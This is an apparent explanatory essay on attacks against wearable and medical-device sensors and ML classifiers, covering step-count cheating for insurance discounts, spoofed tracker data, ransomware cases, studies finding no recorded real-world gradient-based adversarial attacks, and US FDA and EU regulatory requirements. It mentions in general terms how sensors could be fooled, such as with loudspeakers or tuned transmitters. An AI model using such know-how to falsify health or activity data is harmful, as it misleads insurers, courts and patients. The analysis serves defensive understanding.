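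These anecdotes don't show how common the cheating is or how much money anyone made from it. The step counts also vary a lot. Fortune gives 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day for a dog, while Insurance Business' *Looking for a health insurance discount?* reports only 2,500 steps for a dog called Woody. Still, the anecdotes are field evidence, which no computed attack on a wearable has.

In all these tricks, the accelerometer correctly measures real movement, but the software misclassifies it as walking. Northwestern University (2016) announced a way to train phone-based trackers to recognise such cheating. According to Fortune (2016), the study used 14 students, and the training raised the tracker's accuracy from 38% to 84%. If insurers adopted checks like this, cheats would have more reason to try more sophisticated methods, but they would probably try shaking the phone differently first.

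Someone who falsifies tracker data can gain more than a discount. Fereidooni, Classen and colleagues (2017) note that some websites pay active users, and that police and lawyers have begun to use tracker data as evidence in court. A false record could therefore help someone build an alibi.

### Break-ins and disguises

Fereidooni and colleagues reverse-engineered Fitbit trackers and spoofed their activity data through software, without having to fool the motion sensor. That was a research demonstration, but criminals have broken into medical systems.

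The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists some of the events behind its current advice in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). The WannaCry ransomware affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world. In 2020, another ransomware attack forced a German hospital to divert patients. The FDA also lists URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in widely used software components that raised safety concerns about many kinds of medical device. SweynTooth affects Bluetooth Low Energy, a radio link common in wearables, and the FDA issued a safety notice about it.

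The ransomware cases are evidence of real intrusions. The notices are weaker evidence because they describe flaws that an attacker could exploit, without recording that anyone has done so. None of these cases involved a false physical signal at a sensor.

Attackers have also targeted biometric checks, but the recorded cases, such as the masks and deepfakes shown to ID.me, involve cameras. A deepfake is made to look like a particular person, whereas an adversarial example exploits the way a model makes decisions. None of the incidents covered here involves a forged pulse on a stolen wearable.

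### The search for a computed attack

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known search for real adversarial attacks in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or used gradients. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

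*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some were non-malicious tests by academics, and it was unclear who would want to carry out such an attack in real life. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also reports no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this rather than a new search.

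These searches covered collections of AI incidents and well-known papers, which are unlikely places to find an attack on a watch. A victim would be more likely to complain to the manufacturer or report a fault to a regulator, probably without mentioning an attack. In 2016, Fortune reported that customers were suing Fitbit over a heart-rate sensor that, they said, sometimes registered no pulse. Those customers blamed the technology, and someone whose sensor had been made to fail on purpose would have little reason to suspect anything else.

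The device may not hold any better evidence. The FDA advises manufacturers to log security events such as login attempts, changed settings and unusual network traffic, but a loudspeaker beside the watch would cause none of these.

The lack of reports is some evidence against widespread attacks, but it is compatible with a few dozen. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each attack had a 1% chance of reaching a public record. Fifty attacks would then leave no record about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while a thousand would almost certainly leave at least one. If hardly anyone can tell an attack from a fault, the chance of a report is lower than 1%, and the lack of reports is even weaker evidence.

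### Whether the lack of attacks matters

Apruzzese and colleagues mainly argue that attackers choose the method that works with the least money and effort. A security company gave them about 9,000 samples from July 2022 that its deep-learning phishing detector had been uncertain about. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. When the researchers examined a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

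They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past an unknown detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners last, so the attack with the fewest queries was not the quickest to develop. Researchers seldom measure this effort. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human work.

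The argument seems even stronger for wearables. People who run phishing sites face detectors every day, have money at stake and can test a new page in seconds. If they can evade those detectors without using gradients, a person trying to fool a wearable for a discount on health insurance has little reason to use gradients.

However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can also find an adversarial example without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. So even if the record shows no attacks that used gradients, it may still include adversarial examples.

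A more serious objection concerns devices on which lives depend. The FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data, and asks manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead. If a hired tester can exploit it, the FDA expects real attackers to become more able to do so over the device's life. It also warns that problems may be harder to fix after the device goes on sale. This applies especially to sensor hardware, because a company can update the software on a watch that people already own but can't add a filter in front of the converter.

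The economic argument is convincing for step counts. For an insulin pump or a device that calls an ambulance, waiting for the first recorded attack would be reckless, particularly where protection is cheap. Even for these devices, gradient-based attacks aren't the first priority. A manufacturer should secure its Bluetooth link before spending money on training its model against adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common.

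### What US rules ask for

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for "cyber devices". These are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A manufacturer applying to market one must have a plan for dealing with newly discovered vulnerabilities, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's 2026 guidance recommends ways to meet these requirements, but the recommendations are not binding.

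The guidance covers signal integrity mainly as a problem of stored and transmitted data. Under the guidance, manufacturers should assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. They should provide a way to verify the source of important data, for example on the link between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump. They should not rely on cyclic redundancy checks, short codes that reveal accidental errors, because an attacker who changes the data can calculate a new code to match.

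The FDA acknowledges that cryptographic authentication schemes "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity." It recommends checking, where appropriate, that incoming values fall within safe limits. A false pulse of 70 beats per minute that entered through the sensor would pass both the authentication and the range check.

The recommended security tests include malformed inputs, scans for known vulnerabilities and attempts by testers to break in. The list doesn't include a test that aims sound, light or radio waves at a sensor, but it is open-ended, and manufacturers are supposed to show that their protections work against every threat they have identified. A company would therefore have to test for sensor attacks if it included them in its threat analysis, but could miss the problem if it didn't.

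### Ordinary interference and deliberate interference

Medical devices undergo tests for electromagnetic compatibility, the ability to work safely near other electrical equipment. In *Electromagnetic Compatibility (EMC) of Medical Devices* (2022), the FDA recommends testing with disturbances such as radio waves, magnetic fields, static discharges and power surges, at levels suited to where people will use the device. The device should keep performing as specified during continuous interference. The FDA also advises manufacturers to consider common sources of interference that the standards don't adequately cover, including metal detectors, wireless chargers and 5G phones.

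The guidance does not mention deliberate interference. Its tests would help against some attackers, because shielding and filters work against radio waves from any source. But passing shows only that a device withstands the strengths, frequencies and patterns tested. An attacker could hold a transmitter closer, tune it to the wires inside a particular product and vary its strength to imitate a heartbeat. The tests also don't cover sound, so an accelerometer could pass all of them and still respond to a loudspeaker.

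The FDA comes closer to addressing adversarial examples in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It asks manufacturers to describe any quality checks on a model's input data. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the cybersecurity section also includes "model evasion" (fooling a model with altered inputs) among the risks that manufacturers should address. Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy, still described the guidance as a draft in October 2026.

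### Consumer watches and EU law

Many functions of consumer watches face lighter regulation. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for certain non-invasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, glucose or heart rate variability. These products must be for wellness only, pose no safety risk and not replace an authorised medical device. A feature that decides whether someone's heart has stopped is very unlikely to meet these conditions. The exemption is not automatic even for products that do, because the FDA says only that it "may consider" them to be for general wellness, as quoted by the National Law Review. Section 524B applies only to manufacturers that submit a device for marketing review, which a wellness watch may never need.

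EU law regulates medical devices and connected consumer products separately. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires adequate immunity to electromagnetic interference and, as far as possible, protection against unauthorised access. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers connected consumer products but excludes devices under the medical regulation. It requires manufacturers to protect stored, transmitted and processed data from unauthorised changes, but this requirement doesn't address whether the sensor's original reading was accurate.

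The EU's AI Act is more explicit about attacks on models. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires the security of high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, and it names adversarial examples. It does not specify a physical test, so a manufacturer might try to meet the requirement with digital tests alone.
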